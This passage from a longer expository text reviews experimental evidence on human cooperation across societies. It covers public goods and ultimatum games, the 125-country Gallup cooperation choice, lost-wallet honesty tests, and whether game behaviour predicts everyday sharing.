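Herrmann and colleagues explain antisocial punishment mainly as revenge. Someone who loses tokens for contributing little can't see who took them, but the high contributors are the most likely suspects. Across all the cities, students who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Within individual cities, the link was clear in seven and weak or absent in the others. Such revenge could even be selfish, if it deters others from punishing again.

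A one-shot game removes this motive because there is no earlier round to avenge and no later one to influence. *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports such a game with 360 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. Players could also punish one another, spending 1 token for every 2 they removed. Antisocial punishment was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey, and slightly higher in the United States and the United Kingdom. Istanbul students took part in both studies, and in the repeated game Istanbul had ranked sixth of the 16 cities for antisocial punishment.

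Repetition therefore probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, but punishment was also cheaper and could be heavier in the repeated game, which may explain some of it. Weber and colleagues also cite earlier one-shot games by Gächter and Herrmann in which Russian players did punish contributors, while Swiss players hardly ever did. A player who does this in a one-shot game gives up money to hurt somebody who has just helped him, which neither maximises his payoff nor shows generosity.

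### Compatriots and foreigners

A prisoner's dilemma is like a public goods game for two people, each with only two choices. Suppose each player has 10 dollars and can keep it or pass it to the other, and the experimenter doubles any money passed. Each ends with 20 dollars if both pass and 10 if both keep. If only one passes, that player ends with nothing and the other with 30. Each player therefore earns more by keeping, whatever the other does.

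Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran prisoner's dilemmas online with about 18,000 people in 42 high- and middle-income countries. They measured national parochialism, the tendency to cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners. According to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, people favoured their compatriots in 39 of the 42 countries, and by similar amounts from Sweden to Nigeria. The rule of law, effective government, world religions and the prevalence of disease did not predict the strength of this preference.

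Countries differed in how much people cooperated overall, but much less in how strongly they preferred their compatriots. Romano and colleagues linked the differences in overall cooperation to institutions, values and ecological conditions.

In November 2025, psychologists at the University of Cologne published *Beyond ingroup favoritism*, a study of people in 25 nations, in the journal PNAS Nexus. According to the German science news service idw, people were more willing to share with someone, and gave more weight to what that person received, when they saw that person's nation as similar to their own. This held for similarity in culture and in national stereotypes.

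A payoff maximiser would ignore a partner's nationality, because it doesn't affect which choice earns more. These results therefore add to the evidence against pure self-interest. They also mean that most games probably overstate how generous people would be to a stranger from anywhere in the world, because the partners come from the same village, university or country.

### One choice in 125 countries

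The largest comparison was part of the Gallup World Poll, an international survey conducted by telephone or in person with random samples of people. For *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), Andre, Boneva and colleagues added a single decision to the 2021/2022 poll in 125 countries, which together hold 92 per cent of the world's adults. They first tested a version in which people could contribute any amount, but it confused respondents in some countries, so they reduced the choice to two options.

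The interviewer told respondents that they might be paired with someone else from the same country. Each could take either 100 or 70 dollars, or sums of equal buying power in local money. If both took 70, the researchers would give 400 dollars to a charity that offsets carbon emissions.

| | The other person takes 100 | The other person takes 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **You take 100** | You get 100, the other gets 100, no donation | You get 100, the other gets 70, no donation |
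| **You take 70** | You get 70, the other gets 100, no donation | You each get 70, and the charity gets 400 |

Taking 100 dollars always earns a player 30 dollars more than taking 70, so a payoff maximiser takes 100. Andre and colleagues call taking 70 cooperation, but unlike in an ordinary public goods game, the players get no money back from cooperating. If both take 70, each ends up with 30 dollars less than if both had taken 100, so only someone who values the donation will prefer that outcome.

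How much a person must value it depends on what she expects the other to do. Let w be the number of dollars she would give up to have one dollar go to the charity, and p the chance that the other person takes 70. Taking 70 is worthwhile for her if

400 × p × w > 30.

If p is 0.47, w must be above 0.16, so she only has to value a donated dollar at just over 16 cents. If p is 0.69, the threshold falls to 11 cents. Even a person with no wish to return cooperation for its own sake should therefore be more willing to cooperate when she expects others to.

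Worldwide, 69 per cent of people took the 70 dollars. More than half did so in 121 of the 125 countries. The lowest rate was 28 per cent, in Egypt, and the highest were 91 to 92 per cent, in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Because the donation needs two cooperators, a pair's chance of triggering it ranged from 8 per cent (0.28²) to about 84 per cent.

| Region | Countries | People who took 70 dollars (%) |
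|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 | 86 |
| Western Europe | 22 | 83 |
| North America | 2 | 81 |
| South America | 19 | 79 |
| Eastern Europe | 22 | 75 |
| South and East Asia | 21 | 66 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 12 | 62 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 56 |

Most national samples had a few hundred people, so some of this variation is chance, but the spread in national cooperation rates was four times what chance alone would produce. Countries whose people gave similar answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as family, religion and politics, also had more similar cooperation rates.

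Richer countries cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.62 between the cooperation rate and the logarithm of income per head. So did countries with better courts and less corruption, more individualistic values, a looser tradition of extended families and fewer infectious diseases. These features tend to occur together, and Andre and colleagues do not rank them or claim that any of them causes cooperation. Cooperation also rose with foreign trade as a share of the economy, but trade accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation. Trade is a poor measure of the market integration examined in the field studies, since a country can trade heavily while many of its villagers grow their own food.

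Andre and colleagues also compared migrants from different countries living in the same host country. Migrants whose ancestral populations separated longer ago differed more in how often they cooperated. They share the host country's laws and economy, so this suggests that some national differences persist after people move. But many of the migrant groups were very small, and the effect is only 1.5 percentage points for a typical difference in ancestry.

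### What the choice measures

The most serious doubt about the 69 per cent is whether it measures cooperation or concern about the climate. Someone who thinks global warming is exaggerated, or that paying to offset emissions achieves nothing, has no reason to take 70, however much they care about other people. The choice also came straight after questions about global warming, including whether people in the country should try to fight it and whether the respondent would give up 1 per cent of household income to do so. Someone who had just said yes might have felt bound to act accordingly.

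Andre and colleagues found that their national rates are weakly related to how people play for money, so the choice doesn't seem to measure only climate attitudes. The rates rise with the cooperation that Romano and colleagues measured in the same 42 countries, but the two share only about 9 per cent of their variation. Rates also tend to be higher where Herrmann and colleagues' students contributed more, although that link is uncertain because the studies have only 13 countries in common. Climate attitudes are still part of what the choice measures, since the share of people who think their compatriots should fight global warming accounts for 14 per cent of the variation between the 125 countries.

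The stakes were also much smaller than they sound. In the 114 countries where choices could lead to real payments, the researchers drew one country at random and paid a tenth of the respondents there. Interviewers explained these odds before people chose, and the draw later picked Togo. Each decision had a 1 in 1,140 chance (1/114 × 1/10) of counting, so taking $70 instead of $100 cost an average of 30/1,140 dollars, or about three cents.

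Long odds of payment reduce the cost and the donation in the same proportion, so a person who cared only about the results should choose as she would if payment were certain. But they don't reduce the pleasure of feeling generous, or of sounding generous to an interviewer. People could have that pleasure for an expected cost of three cents, so the 69 per cent is probably higher than it would be if everyone had a 100-dollar note in front of them. In the other eleven countries, including Japan, Iran and Portugal, payment was illegal or impractical, so the interviewer asked people only to imagine the decision.

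Refusals may also have raised the figure. About 19 per cent of the people asked to take part in a decision about real money declined. The researchers weighted the remaining answers to match each population's age, sex and education, which would not remove this bias if selfish or suspicious people were more likely to decline. Even if everyone who declined would have taken the 100 dollars, the rate would still be about 0.81 × 69 = 56 per cent.

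Generosity and refusals that risk little money are less of a problem for the comparison between countries, because the odds were the same in Egypt and Sweden. The size of the sacrifice differed, however. The researchers adjusted the sums to buy roughly the same goods everywhere, whereas the field teams usually set the stake at a day's local wage. Thirty dollars' worth of goods is a much larger part of a month's income in Sierra Leone than in Sweden. Some of the link between cooperation and national income may therefore arise because cooperating takes a larger share of poor people's income. Consistent with this, people who took 70 dollars had incomes about 25 per cent higher than others in the same part of the world. Greater cooperation might also make people richer.

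### A review that found no differences

Spadaro and colleagues reached a very different result in 2022 in *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of more than 1,500 experiments on cooperation since 1958. They found no reliable differences between societies and no systematic link between cooperation and culture. They also calculated a cooperation score for each country. Across 65 countries, these scores have no correlation with the national rates in the 125-country experiment.

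Andre and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results conflict with the earlier findings. First, the participants were different, since about 85 per cent of the earlier experiments used students and 80 per cent took place in Western countries. Second, the earlier games varied in group size, pay, the number of options and whether players could talk or punish. Spadaro and colleagues had to estimate and remove the effects of all these features before comparing countries.

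Differences in who took part do not explain the conflict. Andre and colleagues recalculated their national rates using only people under 35 who had finished secondary school, who are much more like students than the full samples are. The new rates agreed slightly better with Herrmann's and Romano's results, but their correlation with the meta-analysis stayed at zero.

The climate donation doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the meta-analysis's scores are also uncorrelated with those of Romano and colleagues, whose game let players win money for each other and involved no charity.

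The meta-analysis adjusted for the variety of games, but errors from the adjustments remain in each country's cooperativeness score. Many countries outside the West also contributed few experiments. Scores this noisy would hardly correlate with anything even if countries really differed, so the failure to find differences is weak evidence that there are none.

Another explanation is more favourable to Spadaro and colleagues. Using one game everywhere makes the results comparable, but they also reflect what people in each country think of that particular game, such as whether they trust climate charities or online experiments. Averaging over hundreds of different games would cancel these reactions out. If such reactions were the only source of the national differences, studies with different games would rank countries in unrelated ways. The rankings do agree, but weakly. We can be fairly confident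 that people in different countries play a given game differently, but much less confident that a country has one general level of cooperativeness that any game would reveal.

The conflict also looks smaller when the differences between countries are compared with those between individuals. When 69 per cent of people make a yes-or-no choice one way, the variance of that choice is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. The national rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so their variance is 0.12² = 0.014. About 7 per cent of the variation therefore lies between countries, a little less than the 10.5 per cent between populations for dictator gifts in the second field round. A comparison of mismatched experiments could easily miss an effect of this size.

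### Beliefs or preferences

People in two countries could value cooperation equally and still behave differently because they expect different things of others. After the choice, the interviewer asked each person how many out of 100 compatriots would take 70 dollars. Andre and three co-authors published the results in *Science* in June 2026 as *Homo cooperans*. The paper covers 101,123 people, twice as many as their working paper, which left out a randomly chosen half of the sample.

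On average, people guessed that 47 per cent of their compatriots would cooperate, 22 points below the actual rate. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that people guessed too low in 124 of the 125 countries. Germans expected 47.6 per cent of their compatriots to cooperate, but 86 per cent did.

Some of this pessimism may arise because interviewers did not pay for accurate guesses, and someone with no idea might say 50. The true rate was above 50 per cent in 121 countries, so people who guessed at random around the middle would look pessimistic nearly everywhere. The guesses were still somewhat informative, since average guesses were higher in countries where more people cooperated. But pessimism about other people is not a general finding of these games. In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, students in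 all four countries overestimated how much others would contribute, even though they earned money for accurate guesses.

People who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. This link ranged from strong in Finland to weak in Egypt. It is hard to interpret, because people may cooperate when they expect others to, but they may also assume that others are like themselves. More altruistic, more patient and more educated people also cooperated more often, while men and women did not differ on average.

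An experiment inside the survey partly separated the two. According to the replication notes by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026), half of the sample received information before choosing. The University of Bonn reports that the researchers picked these people at random and told them that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. The informed group expected more cooperation and cooperated more. Random assignment means that the information caused the increase in cooperation, which was modest according to SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), a summary from Andre's research institute. But hearing that most people worry about the climate may also persuade a person that the donation is worth more.

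Weber and colleagues separated beliefs from preferences more directly. Students in their one-shot game had 20 tokens each and the same return of 0.4 as in the 16-city study. Each student decided how much to contribute. She also filled in a table stating how much she would contribute if the other three contributed an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, knowing that the table might determine her real payment. She also guessed the others' actual average contribution.

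As in Rustagi's Ethiopian game, the table shows her attitude to cooperation separately from her expectations of the others. Her predicted contribution is the amount in the row that matches her guess. If she expects the others to average 8, and she would pay in 4 when they do, the prediction is 4.

| Students in | Average contribution (tokens) | Average guess of what others contributed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
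| United States | 7.10 | 8.88 |
| United Kingdom | 7.88 | 8.72 |
| Morocco | 4.63 | 6.22 |
| Turkey | 5.65 | 8.38 |

The attitudes were fairly similar. In all four countries, the most common type of student was a conditional cooperator, who pays in more when others do. For every extra token that others contributed, the American and British students were willing to add about 0.44 and the Moroccan and Turkish students about 0.29. Weber and colleagues also compared earlier similar experiments and found conditional cooperators about as common in five non-Western samples as in 20 Western ones. People who never contributed made up 12 per cent of the non-Western samples and 21 per cent of the Western ones.

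Weber and colleagues then simulated how much of the gap in contributions between the two pairs of countries came from beliefs and how much from attitudes. Beliefs accounted for 37 per cent and attitudes for 14 per cent. They conclude that beliefs mostly drive the difference. Beliefs do explain more of it than attitudes do, but the two together leave about half of the gap unexplained.

Beliefs also explain a much larger share of the shortfall in contributions in Morocco than in Turkey. Moroccan students expected 2.66 tokens less from others than American students did. If contributions rise by about 0.46 tokens for each token expected from others, as they did in the American tables, this accounts for about 1.2 of the 2.5 tokens by which Moroccan contributions fell short of American ones. Turkish students expected only half a token less than the Americans, which accounts for about 0.2 of their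 shortfall of 1.45 tokens.

Beliefs also mattered in the version with punishment. Students in the United States and the United Kingdom punished free riders about as much as students in Morocco and Turkey did, but the Moroccans expected less punishment than students elsewhere. The chance to punish raised average contributions from 7.10 to 8.06 tokens in the United States and from 7.88 to 10.39 in the United Kingdom, but it made no reliable difference in Morocco or Turkey.

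The Turkish students' low contributions may reflect a difference in preferences that the tables did not capture. Weber and colleagues point to the Global Preference Survey, in which Falk and colleagues (2018) asked people in more than 70 countries about their patience, their attitude to risk and how they treat others. The answers suggest that Moroccans and Turks differ substantially in how readily they return kindness and punish unfairness. Andre and colleagues found that people cooperate more in countries where respondents say they are more willing to punish unfairness at a loss to themselves. This stated willingness accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in cooperation across 73 countries. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and people in some countries may be readier than others to describe themselves that way.

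## Do the games match behaviour in daily life?

Choices in these games cost real money, but the setting is unusual. A visitor hands out a day's wage and asks people to share it with a partner they cannot see. An experimental result is externally valid if it also holds outside the experiment. For these games, that would mean people or societies who give more in them also share more, help more or cheat less in daily life.

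### Parallels with local customs

The Orma of Kenya immediately recognised the public goods game as similar to a harambee, a collection to which households contribute when their community wants a road or a school. The players named the experiment "the harambee game" and contributed generously.

Henrich and colleagues (2005) describe similar parallels elsewhere. When a Lamalera whaling crew brings home a large catch, a designated person cuts it into set shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including some who had no part in the hunt. The ultimatum stake there was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale. Nearly two-thirds of proposers offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more.

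Aché hunters take no share of their own kill. They often leave the animal outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful, and the other households get equal portions. In the ultimatum game, 79 per cent of Aché proposers offered 40 or 50 per cent of the stake, and another 16 per cent offered more than half. However, Kim Hill's comparison of the game to meat sharing may have prompted these offers.

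The Hadza also share meat widely, but they complain about it. Some hunters wait outside the camp until dark so they can sneak meat into their shelters, and anyone who fails to share risks gossip and ostracism. Their low offers and frequent refusals in the games are what one might expect from people who share mainly because others insist.

Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people gain status by giving. Anyone who accepts a gift, even one they didn't ask for, owes something in return. The giver may ask for repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, and a person with unpaid debts loses standing. Someone who grew up with this might refuse 60 per cent of the stake even from a stranger who could never collect, although similar refusals in Ghana and Colombia need another explanation. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the unusual thing about the Au and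 Gnau may be that they make such large offers, but the Aché and the Lamalera whalers made them too.

The Machiguenga and the Tsimane live in largely self-sufficient families and seem to care little about what their neighbours think. The Machiguenga did not have personal names until recently, presumably because they seldom needed to refer to anyone outside their kin. Both peoples made fairly low offers in the ultimatum game, which is consistent with this way of life. The public goods game matches daily life less well, because the Tsimane contributed more than half of their money although they rarely work together outside the family.

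### General generosity or a familiar rule

Daily life could affect play in two ways. A Lamalera whaler might be more fair-minded than a Machiguenga gardener in every situation. Alternatively, players might compare the game to a familiar situation and follow the rule that applies there. Experiments with students show that such resemblances matter. Students contributed less to a public goods game when it seemed like a joint investment than when it seemed like a contribution to a social event, although the payoffs were the same.

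The Orma results allow a rough test. In a real harambee, the Orma expect wealthier households to give more. Wealthier players also contributed more in the public goods game, even after the researchers controlled for age, schooling and income. But wealth did not predict offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not associate with the harambee. If wealthy Orma were simply more generous, they should have given more in both games, so the result suggests that players followed the harambee rule only where it seemed to fit.

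The evidence is weak, however. Only 24 men played the public goods game, and theirs was the only one of 12 data sets from the first field round in which wealth predicted play. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95^12).

Some of the evidence also suggests general dispositions. In the six societies that played both games, average ultimatum offers and average public goods contributions had a correlation of 0.79, although with so few societies this could be chance. Henrich and colleagues think general dispositions and situation-specific rules probably both influence behaviour, to different degrees in different places.

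### Explaining results after the fact

Researchers drew these parallels after they knew how people had played, and a society's customs are varied enough to fit many results. The Aché and the Hadza both share meat widely. If the Hadza had made large offers, their meat sharing would have seemed a good explanation. Since they made small ones, the researchers could instead point out that the Hadza complain about sharing and that their hunters try to avoid it.

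The Achuar and the Quichua, who share the community of Conambo, present a similar problem. They make their living in the same way, and Henrich and colleagues gave both the lowest rank for payoffs to cooperation in their 2004 overview, yet the Achuar made much larger offers. The overview classifies the Achuar as having more ties beyond the family, which might explain the gap. But if the offers had been equal, the researchers could have explained that by everything else the two peoples have in common.

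Gurven and Winking report in *Collective Action in Action* (2008) that villagers in Cachuela, a small Tsimane community, contributed less in a 1999 public goods game than those in any other village tested. This surprised the researchers, because people in Cachuela visited each other, worked together and shared more than people in other villages. Two years later, a series of conflicts ended in violence and the village split up. The low contributions may have reflected distrust that the visiting and sharing had hidden. But the researchers saw this connection only after the split, so the two may be unrelated.

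Using ethnography to explain how people played also risks circular reasoning. The 2004 overview justifies the experiments partly on the grounds that ethnography can provide only circumstantial evidence about people's motives. The games are no longer an independent check on ethnography if researchers rely on it to explain the results. Researchers can avoid this by measuring everyday behaviour separately and comparing it with how each person played.

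### A well, shared food and a village feast

Gurven and Winking compared behaviour in the games with behaviour in daily life among the Tsimane. In late 2002, adults in the village of Cosincho played the dictator and ultimatum games. The researchers had also been recording daily life there, including who ate whose food, who visited whom and who served or drank home-brewed beer.

The village was also digging a well. River water made people ill in the rainy season, so the research team bought concrete and the chief asked all 41 eligible men to help. This was a real public good, since anyone could use the well whether or not he had worked on it. The job took nine days, and 19 of the men worked at least one day.

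If the games measure a general willingness to help others, people who offered more should also have dug more, shared more and served more beer. Only two of the links were close to statistical significance:

| Everyday behaviour | Players compared | Link with dictator gift | Link with ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days worked on the well | 18 | None | None |
| Share of own food eaten by people outside the immediate family | 14 | None | Sharers offered more (p = 0.04) |
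| Time spent visiting other families | 34–35 | None | None |
| Number of companions outside the immediate family | 34–35 | None | None |
| Beer served to visitors | 34–35 | None | None |
| Beer drunk at other people's houses | 34–35 | Drinkers gave less (p = 0.06) | None |

None of these activities predicted which low offers a responder would refuse. In a second village, Fátima, people played the third-party punishment game a week before a priest invited everyone to bring food to a communal feast. Members of ten of the 85 households helped, while adults from 34 ate. How people had played did not predict who helped.

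The samples are small, so any single comparison could easily miss a real link. Gurven and Winking therefore calculated how many of their 20 tests should be significant at a lenient 10 per cent threshold. They would expect about 19 if every true correlation were 0.6, 13 if it were 0.4 and five if it were 0.2. They found two, about as many as chance alone would produce. A strong or moderate link is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

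The everyday activities were also mostly unrelated to each other. Of the 15 possible pairs, only digging the well and serving beer were clearly linked. The games may therefore predict daily life poorly because the Tsimane, and perhaps people in general, are not equally helpful in every situation. The burdens and benefits of helping vary too much. For example, none of the 14 men who lived by the main river, at least 20 minutes' walk from the well, worked on it, and they would hardly have used it. People were more consistent across the games. Those who gave more as dictators also tended to make larger ultimatum offers.

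Game money is also unlike most of what people share because it is a windfall, whereas people have to work for meat or manioc. Gurven and Winking note that players in the dictator game who must first earn their money give away very little.

Research with other groups has had mixed results. Gurven and Winking cite an earlier study that found no relationship between how much food individual Aché shared and how they played, even when other people could see their choices. The Aché custom of sharing meat may therefore resemble their average play without predicting what any one person does. A second study found a weak but statistically significant link between donations in an experiment and actual charitable giving. Other researchers had people play a dictator game in the laboratory and later sent them misaddressed letters containing 10 euros or 20 Swiss francs. Players who had given something in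 the game returned the letters more often than those who had given nothing.

### Villages and particular partners

How people play may depend more on their village than on the individual. In nine Tsimane villages, researchers paid players for guessing the most common dictator gift in their own village. People guessed well, and the gifts roughly matched what they thought proper. Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture Sometimes Matters*, conclude that differences in giving between villages probably reflect what people expect of each other, not stable differences in ideas of fairness. Village may also matter more for everyday help. Gurven and Winking cite a survey in which a person's village explained more of the variation in how much they gave to and worked for other households than wealth, schooling, sex or age did.

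This doesn't show that the villages that give most in games also help each other most. Henrich and colleagues asked in 2005 whether they do, and Cachuela, where people shared a lot but contributed little, is a reason not to assume so.

Researchers can also learn more about daily life from games if players know who their partners are. In one game, each Tsimane woman decided how many plastic beads to take from every other woman in her village. The others could not find out who had taken theirs. As one might expect, women took more beads from those they were quarrelling with over meat or men. But they also took more from friends and close relatives, and fewer from women they called enemies. This surprising result led the researchers to do more fieldwork on competition between women.

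### Giving without knowing it is a game

People in all of these games knew they were taking part in a study. Winking and Mizer (2013) avoided this in Las Vegas, as the blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes. One of their assistants stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. A second told someone waiting alone that he was late for a ride to the airport and gave the person $20 in casino chips. In another version, he added that the person could split them with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people in these two versions gave the man any chips.

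If one person in 20 would have shared, the chance that 60 in a row would keep everything is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. Fewer than one in 20 people would therefore probably share in that situation.

In a third version, the researchers told people about the study. *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the procedure. Players divided 20 dollars' worth of chips between a "KEEP" and a "GIVE" envelope, then added fake chips so that the envelopes felt equally heavy and the researcher could not tell how much they had given. Players in this version shared far more often, although their choices were anonymous.

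Dictators may give because they know they are in a study and think the study is about giving. If so, as the blog post points out, dictator games in different societies might measure what people in each place think they should do in a study of altruism. But players everywhere in the field studies knew they were in an experiment, so that knowledge alone cannot explain why they gave more in some places than in others, unless ideas about what a visiting researcher wants also vary.

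The Las Vegas comparison changed more than whether people knew they were in a study. A reader of the blog Decision Science News objected that a laboratory game explicitly presents the receiver as someone the player could share with, whereas the man on the phone was just a stranger nearby. Commenters on LessWrong added that few people share windfalls with bystanders, and that some may dislike starting conversations with strangers. In the second version the assistant pointed out the other man, which partly answers the first objection, but handing him money would still have been awkward.

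Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, got the opposite result in the Dutch city of Tilburg. He put a transparent envelope containing two five-euro notes through the letterboxes of 40 residents. Each envelope also held a thank-you card and was addressed to a university volunteer, so it looked misdelivered. About half of the residents sent the money on, although this meant a trip to a postbox or to the volunteer's house. Stoop also gave similar envelopes to 40 students and 40 other residents in a laboratory, and to 40 residents who took them home. These groups knew they were in an experiment, and they returned about the same share of the envelopes.

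Stoop concludes that knowing about the study made no difference, but his samples were too small to show this precisely. The return rates in the two laboratory versions differed from the field rate by about five percentage points, and he calculates that confirming a gap of that size would take 1,296 people in each version. His evidence against pure self-interest is more secure, because about half of the people who did not know that anyone was watching returned the envelope, which a payoff maximiser would have kept.

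Ownership probably explains much of the contrast between the two cities. The envelopes in Tilburg belonged to someone else, so keeping the money was close to stealing, whereas the man at the bus stop had no claim to the chips. People who would keep a windfall may still refuse to take what belongs to a stranger. A dictator game lies between these cases, since the experimenter gives the money to one player but introduces another who might expect a share.

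### Lost wallets in 40 countries

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested whether people would return a stranger's property. In 355 cities in 40 countries, research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, cultural venues and public offices. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a shopping list in the local language and business cards showing the supposed owner's name and email address. Some wallets held no money, and others held local currency worth 13.45 dollars. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

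Employees emailed the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Someone who cared only about money would have reported neither kind, keeping any cash and avoiding the effort of writing an email. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also put 94.15 dollars in some wallets. The rate there was 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one.

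Cohn and colleagues tested several selfish reasons why people might report lost wallets more often when they contained money. Security cameras, the presence of other people and stricter lost-property laws in some American states did not explain the difference. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning more money. Employees were not keeping the cash and returning the rest either, since the researchers got back more than 98 per cent of the money in the wallets they collected.

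Concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief fit the results better. Leaving out the key, which mattered only to the owner, lowered the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, which suggests that some people cared about the owner's loss. Survey respondents also said that keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that as the amount of money rises, this dislike can grow faster than the temptation to keep it.

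Few people expected this. Americans asked to predict results in their own country thought people would return 73 per cent of empty wallets but only 55 per cent of those with the most money. Academic economists predicted a smaller fall, from 69 to 66 per cent. Both groups seem to have overestimated how selfish others are, as people did in the 125-country survey.

Reporting rates for lost wallets ranged from 14 per cent to 76 per cent across countries, and national income did not explain most of the differences. The economist Jonathan Schulz, quoted in The New Daily's *Would you return a lost wallet* (2019), suggested that in countries with strong norms of loyalty to one's own group, people might think it wrong to return cash to a stranger when their relatives could have it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same countries also had low reporting rates for wallets that contained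 no money.

### Is an email a good measure of honesty?

Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the study, praised it in Scientific American for measuring honesty with a behaviour that people might encounter in the real world. Its weakness is that it counts only emails. An employee who locked the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back, or handed it to the police, would count as not reporting it. So would one who rarely used email and hoped that somebody else would deal with it. If such habits vary, some of the differences between countries may reflect customs for handling lost property instead of honesty. The recipients were also at work, so their employers' rules may have affected what they did.

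In a follow-up, *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (2025), Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues argue that differences in email use are unlikely to distort the comparison. They also checked wallet reporting against other evidence of dishonesty within single countries, where email habits should be more alike. American cities with more signs of tax cheating and more convictions of corrupt officials had lower reporting rates. So did Italian cities where more people avoided the television licence fee and more public money disappeared without producing any infrastructure. This is good evidence that the emails measure something about honesty, but weaker evidence about rankings of countries, because ways of handling lost property could still vary between countries.

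Tannenbaum and colleagues then compared survey answers with wallet reporting. People reported more wallets in countries where more respondents to the World Values Survey agreed that most people can be trusted. A similar question in the Global Preference Survey, about whether people have only the best intentions, did not predict reporting in this way. Surveys that seem to measure trust can therefore give different results for the same countries, so researchers need to check answers against behaviour. Wallet reporting also predicted national income, productivity and government effectiveness better than nearly all the survey questions did.

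### Vaccination and blood donation

Andre and colleagues compared the cooperation rates from their 125-country experiment with two kinds of behaviour that benefit strangers. The table shows the average difference in each behaviour between countries whose cooperation rates differ by 12 percentage points (one standard deviation).

| National outcome | Countries | Difference for 12 points more cooperation | Share of variation explained (%) |
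|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine | 123 | 8.1 percentage points | 12 |
| Fully vaccinated | 123 | 9.4 percentage points | 16 |
| At least one booster | 114 | 12.1 percentage points | 26 |
| Blood donations per 1,000 people | 113 | 9.9 donations | 37 |

These links show that the experiment measures more than people's reactions to a question about a climate charity. But the comparisons do not control for national income, which is strongly correlated with cooperation. Richer countries could buy more vaccine and can run better blood services, so they might have higher vaccination and blood donation rates even if their people were no more generous. Tannenbaum and colleagues also note that researchers have mainly used blood donation to compare regions within a country, because the rules for donating differ between countries. Andre and colleagues cite a study by Romano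 and colleagues that compared societies' cooperation in games with their behaviour during the pandemic and found no consistent link.

Even a strong correlation between countries would not show that the individuals who cooperate are the ones who get vaccinated. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one country cooperate and 80 per cent are vaccinated, while in an equally large second country both figures are 50 per cent. Suppose also that cooperators in each country are just as likely to be vaccinated as non-cooperators. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of people do both in the first country, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent do both in the second. The correlation between the two countries' rates is perfect, but the correlation between individuals is zero within each country. It is only 0.1 when the two populations are pooled, and that comes entirely from the difference between the countries.

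A country could have high rates of vaccination and blood donation because it has good hospitals, trusted officials or a habit of following public advice, all of which affect cooperators and non-cooperators alike. To find out whether people who cooperate in the games are also more likely to get vaccinated or give blood, researchers would need to know which participants had done so. Because the links between game play and daily behaviour were weak and inconsistent among the Tsimane and the Aché, any such connection between individuals would probably be much smaller than the one between countries.

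## Stakes, misunderstanding, observation and experience

People who care only about money might still look generous in an experiment if the sums are too small to matter to them, if they misunderstand the rules, if they think somebody is watching, or if they have too little practice to know which choices earn the most. Any of these factors might raise average giving. But to explain why the Tsimane accept nearly every offer and the Gusii refuse so many, the factor would also have to vary between societies in a way that matches those differences.

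### Larger stakes

A responder who refuses a tenth of 10 dollars loses 1 dollar, and one who refuses a tenth of 10,000 dollars loses 1,000. Larger stakes should therefore make refusals rarer. Their effect on offers is harder to predict, because a proposer with a large stake gives up more money in an equal split but also loses more if the responder refuses.

Large stakes are expensive, so several researchers ran the ultimatum game in countries with low wages. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, had people in the Slovak Republic play ten rounds, each with a new partner, for stakes worth 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' pay. In the first round, the size of the stake made no clear difference to offers or refusals. Over all ten rounds, responders refused low offers less often when more money was at stake. Even when offered 45 to 49.5 per cent, they refused five of 52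 offers at the lowest stake, four of 75 at the middle one and none of 15 at the highest. Proposers playing for the larger sums slowly learned to offer less.

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested larger stakes with students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Everyone first played for 5,000 rupiah, about two days' spending for a student. In a second round, some pairs played for the same sum, some for 40,000 and some for 200,000, about three months' spending. Proposers offered about as large a share at every stake. Responders refused fewer offers at the higher stakes, partly because very low offers became rarer. For an offer of a given size, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept at the highest stake than at the lowest. This evidence is modest, because the difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045), which assumes in advance that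 large stakes cannot make people refuse more. One student gave up 41,000 rupiah, roughly what he spent in a month, by refusing an offer.

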